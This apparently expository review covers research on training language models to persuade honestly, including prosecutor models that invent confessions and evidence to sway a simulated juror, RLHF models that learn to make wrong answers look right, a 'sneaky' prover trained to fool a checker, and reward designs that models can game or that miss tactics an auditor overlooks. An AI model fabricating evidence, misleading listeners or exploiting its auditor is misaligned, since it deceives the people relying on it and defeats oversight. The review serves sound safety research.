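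Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest positive correlations with belief shifts, but several permitted tactics, including logical argument, also correlated with larger shifts. A developer could therefore hope to train a prosecutor to persuade using only honest tactics. A reward based only on belief cannot favour honest tactics, because the prosecutor receives the same reward for a given shift however it achieves it.

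These are correlations, so they don't show how much any one tactic adds. The prosecutor may also have turned to fabrication when the juror was resisting, which would make it look less effective than it was. In the case of the stolen clothes, just before the model invented the confession, its reasoning focused on the juror's demand for overwhelming proof.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that false claims persuaded people better than true ones. The two results may be compatible, since an invented confession can decide a trial, while an invented statistic in a political chat is only one of twenty claims.

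### Deception or error

A prosecutor who makes an invented claim might know that it is invented or might wrongly believe that it is in the evidence. To tell these apart, Wei and colleagues collected sets of 100 fabricated claims from three stages of training and asked the model, at each stage, whether each claim about the case was true. In one version, the model saw only the case and the evidence. In the other, it resumed the role of prosecutor just before the point where the claim had appeared and had to answer a question from the judge truthfully.

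Fabrications from later in training were easier for the model to recognise, which suggests they had become more blatant. But on a fixed set of claims, the model made more mistakes the longer it had trained, and more in the prosecutor's role than outside it. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrications are errors rather than deliberate deception.

The test result has another possible explanation. Every claim in the test was a fabrication, so a model that had only become more likely to answer "true" would look worse at recognising fabrications. Some of the claims may also have been poor examples. The one that Wei and colleagues print, from a murder trial in which the victim had apparently been mistaken for a ghost, is that no one reported seeing a phantom that night. Under the auditor's instructions, such statements about what is absent are not fabrications, and a model could reasonably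 guess that this one was true.

The reasoning the models write before arguing suggests that neither explanation is quite right. In a forgery case, Qwen3-8B listed the kinds of evidence that would remove the juror's remaining doubt, including a handwriting expert and bank records, gave them new evidence numbers, and presented them in court. The model seems to have made up evidence to fit its argument rather than misremembered the list.

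### Four remedies

Wei and colleagues first tried giving the prosecutor a longer prompt that defined all 42 tactics, listed the forbidden ones, and banned inventing or exaggerating evidence.

They also tried fine-tuning the prosecutor on clean examples before reinforcement learning. A model prosecuted 200 of the training cases, the auditor discarded every game with a forbidden tactic, and the prosecutor learned to imitate 614 of the remaining games. The examples came from the prosecutor's own model in one version and from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, in another.

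The third remedy was to subtract a penalty from the reward for each forbidden tactic the model used, and the fourth was to train the model to recognise fabricated evidence.

The table gives the results against the stubborn juror. Wei and colleagues do not state every baseline, so the last column gives the most natural reading of each.

| Remedy | Forbidden tactics per game (4B / 8B) | Juror's belief shift (4B / 8B) | Compared with |
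|---|---|---|---|
| List of tactics, before reinforcement learning | −6.2% / −13.8% | not stated | Original model with the ordinary prompt |
| List and the model's own clean examples, before reinforcement learning | −19.2% / −27.2% | not stated | Same |
| List and GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples, before reinforcement learning | −45.1% / −16.4% | not stated | Same |
| List and penalty, after 200 steps | −56.7% / −55.3% | +27.3% / +26.0% | Model before reinforcement learning |
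| List, GPT-5.4-mini's examples and penalty, after 200 steps | −72.1% / −60.5% | +31.0% / +48.5% | Model before reinforcement learning |
| Training to recognise fabrications, after 100 steps | almost unchanged | not stated | Model trained on belief shift alone |

The gains in belief shift must be relative to the model before reinforcement learning, because a 27% improvement on the 0.86 reached without a penalty would be 1.09, above the maximum of 0.9. The falls in forbidden tactics probably use the same baseline. If they were instead relative to the model trained on belief alone, which used at least 25% more forbidden tactics than the original, the falls since the start of training would be somewhat smaller.

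The list and the clean examples helped at first, but the models soon returned to forbidden tactics when reinforcement learning rewarded only belief. Those trained on GPT-5.4-mini's examples still used these tactics somewhat less than the others. In one game, Qwen3-4B wrote in its reasoning that it would make no false claims, then cited a letter with a date and a record of verification that were not in the evidence. This partly answers the question that Costello and colleagues' experiments left open. At least in these small models, rules in the prompt were not very effective against training that rewarded breaking them.

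The penalty had a lasting effect because it changed what training rewarded. If the percentages apply to the original shifts of 0.49 for Qwen3-4B and 0.37 for Qwen3-8B, the list and penalty together raised them to about 0.62 and 0.47. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's examples raised them to about 0.64 and 0.55. This combination therefore kept roughly 40% of the persuasion gained by training on belief alone.

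Both models became more persuasive and used fewer forbidden tactics than they did at the start. Combining the penalty with GPT-5.4-mini's examples worked best overall, with results comparable to those of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Adding the prosecutor's own clean examples to the penalty made little difference, which suggests that GPT-5.4-mini's examples helped by showing effective honest arguments that the small models rarely found for themselves.

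The invented claims used to train the model to recognise fabrications averaged fewer than 10 words and the real evidence about 33, so the model could have learned to judge by length. Wei and colleagues therefore added real evidence with one detail changed and real evidence in different words. The model became nearly perfect at recognising fabrications but used about as many forbidden tactics as before. Models trained with the penalty used fewer forbidden tactics but did not get much better at recognising fabrications.

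Training a model to recognise fabrications may still be useful. The model trained this way earned its full reward even when it used them. Adding a penalty would give it a reason to use what it had learned, but Wei and colleagues did not test the two together.

### The penalised reward

With the penalty, the reward for a game is

*r* = (μ₃ − μ₀) + 0.1*f* − 0.3 Σ *x*ₖ

where μ₀ is the juror's starting belief, μ₃ is the belief after the third round, and *f* is the score for correct format. For each of the 11 forbidden tactics, *x*ₖ is 1 if the auditor finds it anywhere in the game and 0 if not.

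The stubborn juror's belief can shift by at most 0.9. The penalty for three forbidden tactics is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so a prosecutor who used three and made the juror certain of guilt would get no more reward than one who used none and left the juror's belief unchanged. A forbidden tactic is worth using only if it adds more than 0.3 to the juror's belief.

Suppose an honest argument would raise the juror's belief from 0.1 to 0.6, for a reward of 0.5 (ignoring the format bonus). An invented confession might raise it to 0.95, for a reward of 0.55 after the 0.3 penalty, which is still higher than the reward for honesty. If the honest argument would instead raise the belief to 0.8, its reward would be 0.7, and inventing the confession would reduce that to 0.55.

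Under a fixed penalty, a model gains most from fabrication when the real evidence is weakest. In a criminal trial, those are also the cases where the defendant is most likely to be innocent. An average fall in forbidden tactics could hide this pattern, so a developer would need to look at weak and strong cases separately.

The effect of a penalty also depends on the scale of the reward. In Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, a persuader earns 3 points if the simulated listener accepts its proposal and loses 3 if the listener rejects it. It can earn more from a judge's score for its strategy and from changes in the listener's answers to questions such as whether it feels more open to the proposal. Liu and colleagues report that the listener fully accepted in 52.5% of conversations, compared with 25.8% for the best untrained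 model. With these rewards, a penalty of 0.3 would be only a twentieth of the 6-point difference between rejection and acceptance. The penalty would have to be about 2 points to carry the same weight as in Wei and colleagues' experiment, where it is a third of the largest possible shift.

### Why distortion fell less than coercion

Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics, and distortion was harder to remove. The form of the penalty may partly explain this. The auditor scores each tactic as present or absent, so the penalty for fabrication is 0.3 whether the model invents one fact or six, and it does not discourage further fabrication after the first. If each invented fact raised the juror's belief by 0.06, one would not outweigh the penalty, but six would add 0.36, which is more than the penalty.

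GRPO adds to the problem because it compares attempts at the same case with each other. An attempt with two fabrications receives the same penalty as one with six, so the penalty doesn't favour the one with fewer. If every attempt at a case contains a fabrication, the penalty lowers all their rewards equally and has no effect on which ones training favours. The model learns to stop fabricating only when some of its attempts at a case contain no fabrications.

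But the auditor scores coercion the same way, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The scoring may matter more for fabrication, because a second invented witness gives the juror something new, while a second demand to convict mostly repeats the first. Coercion may also be easier to give up. The prosecutor can drop a demand to convict and keep the rest of its case, but without the invented confession its case may be weak. If some fabrications are errors, they may also be harder for a model to avoid than threats or demands.

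Penalizing each fabricated claim would help to separate these explanations. If fabrication then fell as much as coercion, the present-or-absent scoring was probably the main cause. Wei and colleagues used only one form and one size of penalty.

### Hard limits and zero rewards

Wei and colleagues describe their goal as maximising persuasion while keeping honesty above a minimum, but a fixed penalty does not guarantee any minimum. The prosecutor still benefits from a dishonest tactic whenever the gain exceeds the penalty, so the amount of dishonesty depends on how much it can gain.

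With a hard limit, the developer chooses how much dishonesty to tolerate, such as fabrications in 5% of games, and adjusts the penalty during training until the model meets that limit. For example, she could raise the penalty by half of any excess over 5%. If 40% of games contained fabrications, the penalty would rise by 0.5 × 0.35, from 0.3 to 0.475, and it would keep rising until the rate fell to 5%.

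This avoids guessing the right penalty, but a limit on the average would let the remaining fabrications concentrate in the weakest cases. The method also depends on an accurate auditor. If the auditor wrongly flagged 6% of honest games, the prosecutor could not meet a 5% limit even if it were always honest, and the penalty would rise indefinitely.

A stricter rule would give zero reward to any message that contains a false claim, however persuasive it is. In the example above, the honest argument would earn 0.5 and the one with the invented confession would earn nothing. But an honest argument can earn less than zero. If it lowered a neutral juror's belief from 0.5 to 0.3, it would earn −0.2, and lying would earn more. The reward for a message with a false claim should therefore be lower than the worst reward an honest message can receive.

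The rule also works better when it is applied from the start of training than when it is added later to correct a model that already fabricates often. If fabrications occur at random, a model that averages one per game has none in about 37% of games, so at least one of eight attempts at a case is almost always free of them. A model that averages six has a game without fabrications only about once in 400, so eight attempts would include one only about 2% of the time. The other 98% of the time, all eight attempts would get the same reward and the model would learn nothing from them.

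False alarms would teach the model to make fewer and vaguer claims. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of true claims, an honest message with five claims loses its reward about 10% of the time, but one with twenty loses it 33% of the time. This matters because the number of claims was one of the best predictors of persuasion in the political experiments. A penalty for each flagged claim would reduce the reward less when there is a single false alarm.

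### Penalising false beliefs

All of these rules target what the persuader says, so they do not stop it from misleading with true claims. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, instead used reinforcement learning to penalise what the listener ends up wrongly believing. In their main task, a seller tries to persuade a simulated buyer to view a house. Five facts about the house are known: it has a garage and a basement, but it is not big, the neighbourhood is not quiet, and there is no backyard. Their measure, *belief misalignment*, is

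(distance from the truth after the conversation − distance before) ÷ number of messages from the seller

where the distance is the sum of the gaps between the buyer's beliefs and the true answers. A seller can score badly without saying anything false if the conversation leaves the buyer with a wrong impression. Twenty people rated 60 conversations for deceptiveness, and their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment, compared with 0.61 for a count of the seller's false statements.

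The measure can show an improvement even when the buyer becomes more wrong about three facts out of five. Suppose she starts at 50% on all five. The seller truthfully mentions the garage and basement, which raises her belief in both to 95%. This good impression also raises her belief in each of the three attractive features that the house lacks to 70%. Her beliefs about the garage and basement have moved 0.9 closer to the truth in total, and the others have moved 0.6 away from it, so the net score is an improvement. A stricter version would count only movements away from the truth.

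The task reward in the table measures the seller's success, and lower misalignment is better.

| Model or training | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before any fine-tuning | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama 8B Instruct, the standard assistant version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 70B Instruct, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuning on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
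| Reinforcement learning for task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Reinforcement learning against belief misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Abdulhai and colleagues report that their best method reduced deception by 77.6% compared with Llama 8B Instruct, from 0.49 to 0.11. The reduction is 74% compared with the model they started from. They say task performance did not fall significantly, but the task reward was about a quarter lower.

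Some of that loss may come from training that didn't work well rather than from honesty, because reinforcement learning for task reward alone, which used a different algorithm, also ended at 0.40. An honest seller should also lose some viewings when the house is small and noisy.

Filtered fine-tuning looks better for a developer who wants to keep a model persuasive. It kept the original task reward and cut misalignment by 40% from the starting model. Training on clean examples had a less lasting effect in Wei and colleagues' study, but they then trained their models further on belief shift alone. Abdulhai and colleagues' filtered model had no such training afterwards. Imitating honest examples may be enough as long as no later reward works against it.

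Even when told to be truthful, the larger Llama left buyers with more false beliefs than any other model in the table, which suggests that relying on instructions is risky.

### Rewarding support from the evidence

Training can also reward arguments that the evidence supports. In Tamo, Lu and colleagues' *EvidenceRL* (2026), models diagnose heart patients or answer bar-exam questions and explain their reasoning. A separate model estimates the probability that each piece of evidence supports the reasoning and the probability that it contradicts the reasoning. The score is the first probability minus the second, and the reward gives it twice the weight of a correct answer.

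For Llama-3.2-3B, the share of diagnoses that were both correct and well supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%, and its overall diagnostic score rose from 37.0 to 54.5. On the bar exam, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers that were well supported rose from 32.8% to 67.6%. So training for faithfulness doesn't have to make a model less useful. However, these models had no listener to persuade, and Tamo and colleagues measured support with the same formula they had used in the reward.

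A developer would need to change that formula before using it to train a persuader, because it keeps only the strongest score, whether positive or negative. If one medical report supports the reasoning at 0.9 and another contradicts it at −0.6, the reward is 0.9 and the contradiction has no effect. A persuader could learn to build its case on one favourable document. Tamo and colleagues also report the average score, which would be 0.15 here and would reflect the conflict.

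### One model as juror and auditor

In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror, checked arguments for forbidden tactics to set the penalty, and did the same check for the final results. Training therefore rewarded any argument that persuaded this model without its detecting a forbidden tactic, including dishonest arguments whose tactics it missed. Part of the measured fall in forbidden tactics could be due to the model detecting a smaller share of them.

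The auditor's instructions leave several ways to avoid the penalty, because they do not count unjustified conclusions, exaggerated certainty or statements about missing evidence as fabrication or misrepresentation. In the stolen clothes case, the prosecutor trained with the penalty no longer invented a confession or a video. But one defendant's wife had testified that she carried the bag into the front room herself and put it on her bed, which might suggest a more innocent explanation. The prosecutor never mentioned this in the two rounds that Wei and colleagues print, and the juror's belief in guilt rose to 82%.

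Human reviewers checked the auditor's verdicts on 11 tactics in 30 games and agreed with 95% of them, which leaves about 16 disagreements. Agreement on the six most common tactics was 91%, which also leaves about 16, so nearly all the disagreements involved tactics that the models used. The reviewers saw the auditor's verdicts before judging, which may have made them more likely to agree. Their sample included games from penalised models after 100 steps, but not after 200, when a model would have had more time to learn what the auditor misses.

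A better test would use an auditor that had no part in training, and people who judged late games without seeing any verdicts. Wei and colleagues tried DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the juror and found a similar pattern. This makes it less likely that the prosecutors had only learned to exploit one juror's weaknesses, but it does not test the auditor.

The prosecutors were also small models. Qwen3-14B gave similar results, but GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 reached a comparable trade-off without this training, so it is unclear how much a penalty would improve such models. Larger models can still use dishonest tactics. Wei and colleagues cite a report by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, that Claude Opus 5 used them to get better prices from suppliers in a simulated business.

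All the listeners in these experiments were models. Wei and colleagues cite *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* (Bozdag et al., 2026). A juror that gives up correct beliefs easily would reward pressure that a person might resist. People might also respond better to honest arguments than the simulated jurors did, in which case the penalty would reduce persuasiveness less.

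The reward also did not depend on whether the defendant was guilty. A prosecutor that used only real evidence earned the same reward for convicting an innocent person as for convicting a thief. The penalty could therefore reduce dishonest tactics without making the prosecutor more persuasive against guilty defendants than against innocent ones.

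## Rewarding answers that convince a listener only when they are right

A developer who has an answer key can reward a model for convincing a listener of right answers and penalise it for convincing her of wrong ones. Researchers have tried versions of this on school mathematics and trivia questions, with some success in tests with people.

### What can go wrong when training rewards approval

These methods address a failure that Wen, Zhong and colleagues set out to measure in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for output that people approve of, usually by using a reward model to predict their approval. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, the model can get more reward by making wrong answers look right.

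Wen and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters. The first answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In separate versions of the training, its reward model learned either from people's judgments of such arguments or from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots. The second model wrote programs and was rewarded if a program passed the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test the dataset had for it, 34 on average.

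For 250 questions per task, people then judged output from before and after training. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judged arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
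| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. In the first row, people's judgments were less accurate than random guesses. Wen and colleagues found that the trained models invented more believable evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed all the tests the students wrote.

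These figures may be unreliable. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people. The table is therefore more useful for showing how to measure the failure than for estimating its size.

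*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also provides later evidence that training for approval can reward misleading language. In the paper, RLHF raised the share of replies with the evaluator's top rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a test with a marketplace setting, it also increased paltering, empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims. These results do not measure how often people accept wrong answers.

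Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correctness itself. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The comparison comes from the same disputed experiments, but it suggests that including correctness in the reward could help.

### A reward that depends on correctness and acceptance

In the simplest version, the persuading model earns +1 when the listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, and −1 otherwise. Suppose she accepts any answer that sounds sure and rejects any that sounds unsure. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, it earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average by sounding sure and −0.2 by sounding unsure. If its chance is 30%, it earns −0.4 by sounding sure and 0.4 by sounding unsure. The model therefore earns the most on average by sounding sure when it is more likely right than wrong, and unsure otherwise.

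Under a reward for acceptance alone, sounding sure earns +1 every time. The model should always sound sure, even when it is guessing.

A developer can also penalize one kind of mistake more than the other. If the penalty for a wrong answer that the listener accepts is 3 instead of 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right averages −0.6 by sounding sure and −0.2 by sounding unsure. Sounding sure is the better choice only when its chance of being right is above two-thirds. A medical service might want a threshold at least that high.

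The persuader could earn the reward by laying out its reasoning so that the listener can check it herself, or by giving her a reliable signal of how much to trust its answer. Researchers have built a training method around each approach.

### Prover-verifier games

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a large model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became harder to check. They grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and were largely unintelligible late in training. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging less optimised ones.

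The game adds a checker, which Kirchner and colleagues call the verifier. It is a smaller model whose initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the persuader's. The persuader, or prover, earns a reward for convincing the checker with correct solutions in its helpful role and with incorrect ones in its sneaky role.

In each round, the researchers first train the checker to score right solutions higher than wrong ones, using an equal number of each from the original model and the persuaders of earlier rounds. They then hold the checker fixed and train the persuader against it in both roles, using a separate set of problems. By the end of a round, the persuader in its sneaky role has usually found some kind of wrong solution that the checker accepts. The researchers add these solutions to the next checker's training data, so the same trick stops working and the persuader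 has to find another.

The game is designed to achieve two properties. *Completeness* means that the helpful persuader's solutions are right and the checker accepts them. *Soundness* means that the checker rejects every wrong solution, including those from a persuader trying to fool it. Kirchner and colleagues prove that both properties hold exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the checker first commits to a way of judging and the persuader then responds as well as it can. The proof assumes that the persuader can produce any solution, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find the equilibrium.

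The reward used in practice was more complicated. For each problem, the persuader writes a batch of solutions in one role, helpful or sneaky, and the checker scores them. Suppose the scores in a helpful batch are 3, 1, 0 and −2, which average 0.5. The top solution is 2.5 above average, so it earns +2.5 if it is right and −2.5 if it is wrong. The next earns +0.5 or −0.5. The two below average get −1 whether they are right or wrong. In a sneaky batch, the above-average solutions earn the positive reward if they are wrong and the negative one if they are right.

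This reward sometimes penalises a right solution more than a wrong one. For example, a wrong solution that the checker scores half a point above average loses 0.5, while a right but unconvincing one loses 1. Kirchner and colleagues tried a stricter version, in which a right solution from the helpful role always received a higher reward than a wrong one, but it trained worse. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the checker could learn to recognise a style instead of finding mistakes.

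Under the looser reward, the helpful role solved more problems over successive rounds, and the sneaky role took longer to find wrong solutions that convinced the listener. Its early solutions contained several obvious errors, but later ones were subtler. In one of these, about painting an apartment, the persuader divides 1,150 square feet by 400, gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, and concludes that the job needs four gallons of paint instead of three.

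Training became unstable and produced gibberish when the checker had one ten-thousandth of the persuader's computing power. A checker as large as the persuader did not become harder to fool over the rounds, perhaps because a persuader can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues note that better training settings might have fixed either problem.

### The test on people

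In the main human test, 75 people had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, and the researchers collected 15,983 judgements after excluding four people who did no better than chance. Participants judged the helpful persuader's solutions more accurately and quickly over the rounds. By the end, they judged these solutions as accurately as the original model's, and the persuader was solving substantially more problems.

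Writing for the small checker also kept the solutions clear for these people, even though the checker had no contact with them. But people were no better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than they had been with the original model. The game prevented the loss of clarity that came with training for correctness alone. More of the solutions were also right, so a listener should have ended up accepting more right answers.

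Kirchner and colleagues also report that people became worse at spotting the sneaky role's errors as training went on. This result is weaker because it comes from a pilot study with ten people. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their judgements.

If the result is real, it is a sign that the game works, but it is also a drawback. The same model plays both the helpful and the sneaky persuader, and a few lines in the prompt switch its role, so a developer who released it would be releasing a model trained to deceive. Training a separate model for each role would avoid this, and Kirchner and colleagues did train separate sneaky models for some of their tests of the checker.

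### The cost of making answers easier to check

OpenAI reports that training with the game produced only half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% with the game and 80% with training for correctness alone. If both reports are right, the original model solved about 40% of the problems. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a *legibility tax*.

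Whether clearer answers are worth the lost accuracy depends on how the listener uses them. Suppose two models each answer 100 problems, with acceptance rates invented for illustration. The more accurate model gets 80 right, and a hurried listener accepts 75% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, or 60 right and 10 wrong. The clearer model gets 60 right, and she accepts 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, or 54 right and 4 wrong. With the clearer model, she accepts six fewer answers of each kind. She might prefer the more accurate model for homework help and the clearer one for drug doses.

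It may be possible to train for clear explanations without losing accuracy. In the experiments by Kirchner and colleagues, the persuader had to work out the answer and explain it in the same solution. They suggest instead letting one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and training another to turn the result into a clear justification.

Kim and Lee built such a system. A *solver* is trained only to get the right answer, and a *translator* then rewrites its solution to convince a checker while keeping the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, which has access to the right answer, writes convincing solutions for wrong answers. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game reached 22.3%, though they say this may partly be because its persuader had to write its proof without working through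 the problem first.

This result is good for accuracy but provides little evidence about persuasion. Kim and Lee did not run a test on people and observed only that the solutions became shorter and better organised. They also used much weaker models than Kirchner and colleagues had in 2024, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as solver and translator. The translator keeps the solver's wrong answers, so about 43% of its solutions support an incorrect result. The accuracy figures do not show how often a checker or a person would accept those solutions.

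Kim and Lee's reward is somewhat concerning because it favours a translation slightly more convincing than average even when the solver's answer is wrong. In that case, if a translation scores above the average of its group of four, they penalise it in proportion to its score. The way they scale the scores limits this penalty to about 1.7, while a translation that scores below the average loses 2.

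A translated solution also doesn't have to describe how the solver reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues accept this. They call a solution legible if someone can check whether it is correct, and they treat an account of the model's actual reasoning as a separate goal. Being able to check the solution may be enough for someone who only needs to know whether to rely on the answer.

### Sounding sure only when right

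Many answers have no steps to check, so someone who asks, for example, which film made a song famous has to decide how far to trust the reply. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models so that listeners could decide this from how sure the answer sounded. The name stands for listener-aware calibration for implicit and explicit confidence. Explicit confidence is a phrase like "I'm 90% sure", and implicit confidence comes from tone and detail.

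The researchers took 10,000 trivia questions and had Mistral-7B, a small open model, write ten answers to each. A second copy of Mistral-7B played the listener. They instructed it not to use its prior knowledge and removed the answer from the text, leaving only the wording around it. The listener gave a probability of accepting each answer, and the researchers counted any probability above the median as acceptance.

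Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then ranked the outcomes. The two best, ranked equally, were when the listener accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one. Rejecting a right answer came next, and accepting a wrong answer was worst. For each question, they paired answers that led to better outcomes with answers that led to worse ones. They trained the persuader on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred text in each pair more probable and the other less so, without a separate reward model.

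They estimated how often the simulated listener would give a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. Training raised this from 54% to 74% for Mistral-7B. A comparison model trained only to prefer right answers reached 58%, so most of the gain depended on including the listener in the training. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the rise was from 53% to 80%, compared with 65% for training on correctness alone.

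Five people then judged answers to 100 trivia questions. The researchers presented the answers as a teammate's and left out the questions whose answers the five people already knew.

| | Original Mistral-7B | After LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 (84%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 (76%) | 17 of 41 (41%) |
| Average reward on the +1 and −1 scale above | 0.04 | 0.38 |

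The persuader remained about as convincing when it was right and became much less convincing when it was wrong, which is the result needed under the strictest reading of the question. The fall in accepted wrong answers is statistically significant. The evidence that right answers remained as convincing is much weaker, because with 37 in each group the true change could be anything from a fall of 20 points to a rise of about 15.

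The improvement came mainly from the trained model hedging more and declining to answer more often. With the simulated listener, it gave no answer to 25% of questions, up from under 1%, although every training example contained an answer. The original model had been less accurate on the questions that the trained model declined, so the trained model was declining the right ones. The results show no sign that training made correct advice more persuasive, as acceptance of right answers stayed flat at best.

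The trained model also became blunter. When asked in which month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, it answered "December", gave its confidence as 100%, and offered the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues worry that people would find this rude. The rationale is also a poor reason to believe the answer. In a prover-verifier game, the listener can look for the mistake in a solution, but here she can judge only the model's manner. That works if the manner is a reliable guide to whether the answer is right, but anyone could train another model to copy the manner without being reliable.

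LACIE also does not discourage fabrication in support of a right answer. Before training, Mistral-7B supported the same correct date by saying it remembered reading about the attack in school. The method counts an invented memory among the best outcomes if it gets the listener to accept a right answer. The trained model gave more details in its answers than the original, and the method rewards those details for making the answer sound sure, whether or not they are true.

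### Giving the listener a probability

Sorting answers into accepted and rejected is crude when a reply contains many claims or the listener needs to weigh several possibilities. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) instead rewarded a model for text that let a reader make good forecasts. The model writes a passage, a simulated reader uses it to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the right answer.

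Suppose a patient has condition A with probability 60% and condition B with probability 40%. If a confident note leaves the doctor 95% sure of A, its average reward is 0.6 × ln 0.95 + 0.4 × ln 0.05, or −1.23. A note that leaves her 60% sure of A averages −0.67, the highest possible. In tests with people and with models, Band and colleagues found that their version of Llama 2 7B was significantly better calibrated than versions trained for factual accuracy, with comparable accuracy.

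More recent work has mostly dropped the listener and instead asks the model to state its confidence as a number. Rewarding correctness alone can encourage guessing, because a wrong guess isn't penalized. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier score, which is the squared gap between that 1 or 0 and the model's stated confidence. A model that is certain of its answer earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.

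This design also closes a loophole in the simple +1 and −1 reward. A model facing a hard question could give an answer it knows is wrong and sound unsure about it. The listener would reject the answer, and the model would earn +1 for certain, compared with an average of 0.2 or 0.4 for its honest best guess in the earlier example. With the Brier score, a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0. An honest guess with probability *p* of being right, stated with confidence *p*, always does at least as well because it earns *p*² on average, which is 0.36 at 60% and 0.09 at 30%.

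Some scoring rules can reward a model for giving a wrong answer on purpose. *Beyond Binary Rewards* uses the Brier score partly because its penalty is bounded, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, whereas a logarithmic penalty can grow without limit. If the reward were correctness plus the logarithm of the confidence placed on what turned out to be true, an honest guess at 60% would earn −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0. Band and colleagues' logarithmic reward does not encourage deliberate wrong answers, because it scores the reader's belief in the right answer rather than the model's confidence in whichever answer it chose.

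The loophole seems to matter in practice. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that badly designed rewards led models to game the confidence score, which reduced accuracy mainly on harder questions, where a model loses the least reward by giving up on the right answer. LACIE's ranking has the same weakness in theory, because it ranks a wrong answer that the listener rejects as highly as a right answer that the listener accepts. But the trained models were about as accurate as before on the questions they answered. The training was short and used only answers that the original model had written, which may have left little room to exploit the ranking.

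*RL-ARC* (October 2026) builds on the combined reward, keeping correctness minus the Brier score and adding the model's stated confidence in its reasoning. But stated confidence helps a listener only if she takes it into account, and these rewards do not depend on her reaction. The best evidence that training can make people accept right answers and reject wrong ones therefore still comes from the 2024 experiments, which used small or older models and easy questions.

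### Questions without an answer key

Computing any of these rewards requires knowing the right answer, but persuasion often matters most on questions that have no agreed answer. Kirchner and colleagues list this as a limitation and expect their method to be less useful where reliable answers are too expensive to collect.

The answer key is needed only during training, though. Once a model has learned to write checkable solutions or to sound unsure when it is guessing, it might do the same on questions that nobody can mark. Kirchner and colleagues hope that training on many subjects with known answers would carry over to such questions, but they trained on only one subject.

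There is some evidence that this training carries over from one factual subject to another. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested their trivia-trained model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The model's truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, compared with 0.39 for the model trained on correctness alone, while its informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90. Band and colleagues' model remained well calibrated on scientific and biomedical questions and in writing biographies, none of which it had trained on. But the researchers could measure this transfer only because these subjects have right answers. When a model argues about immigration or rent control, its confidence might not be as reliable a sign of whether it is guessing.

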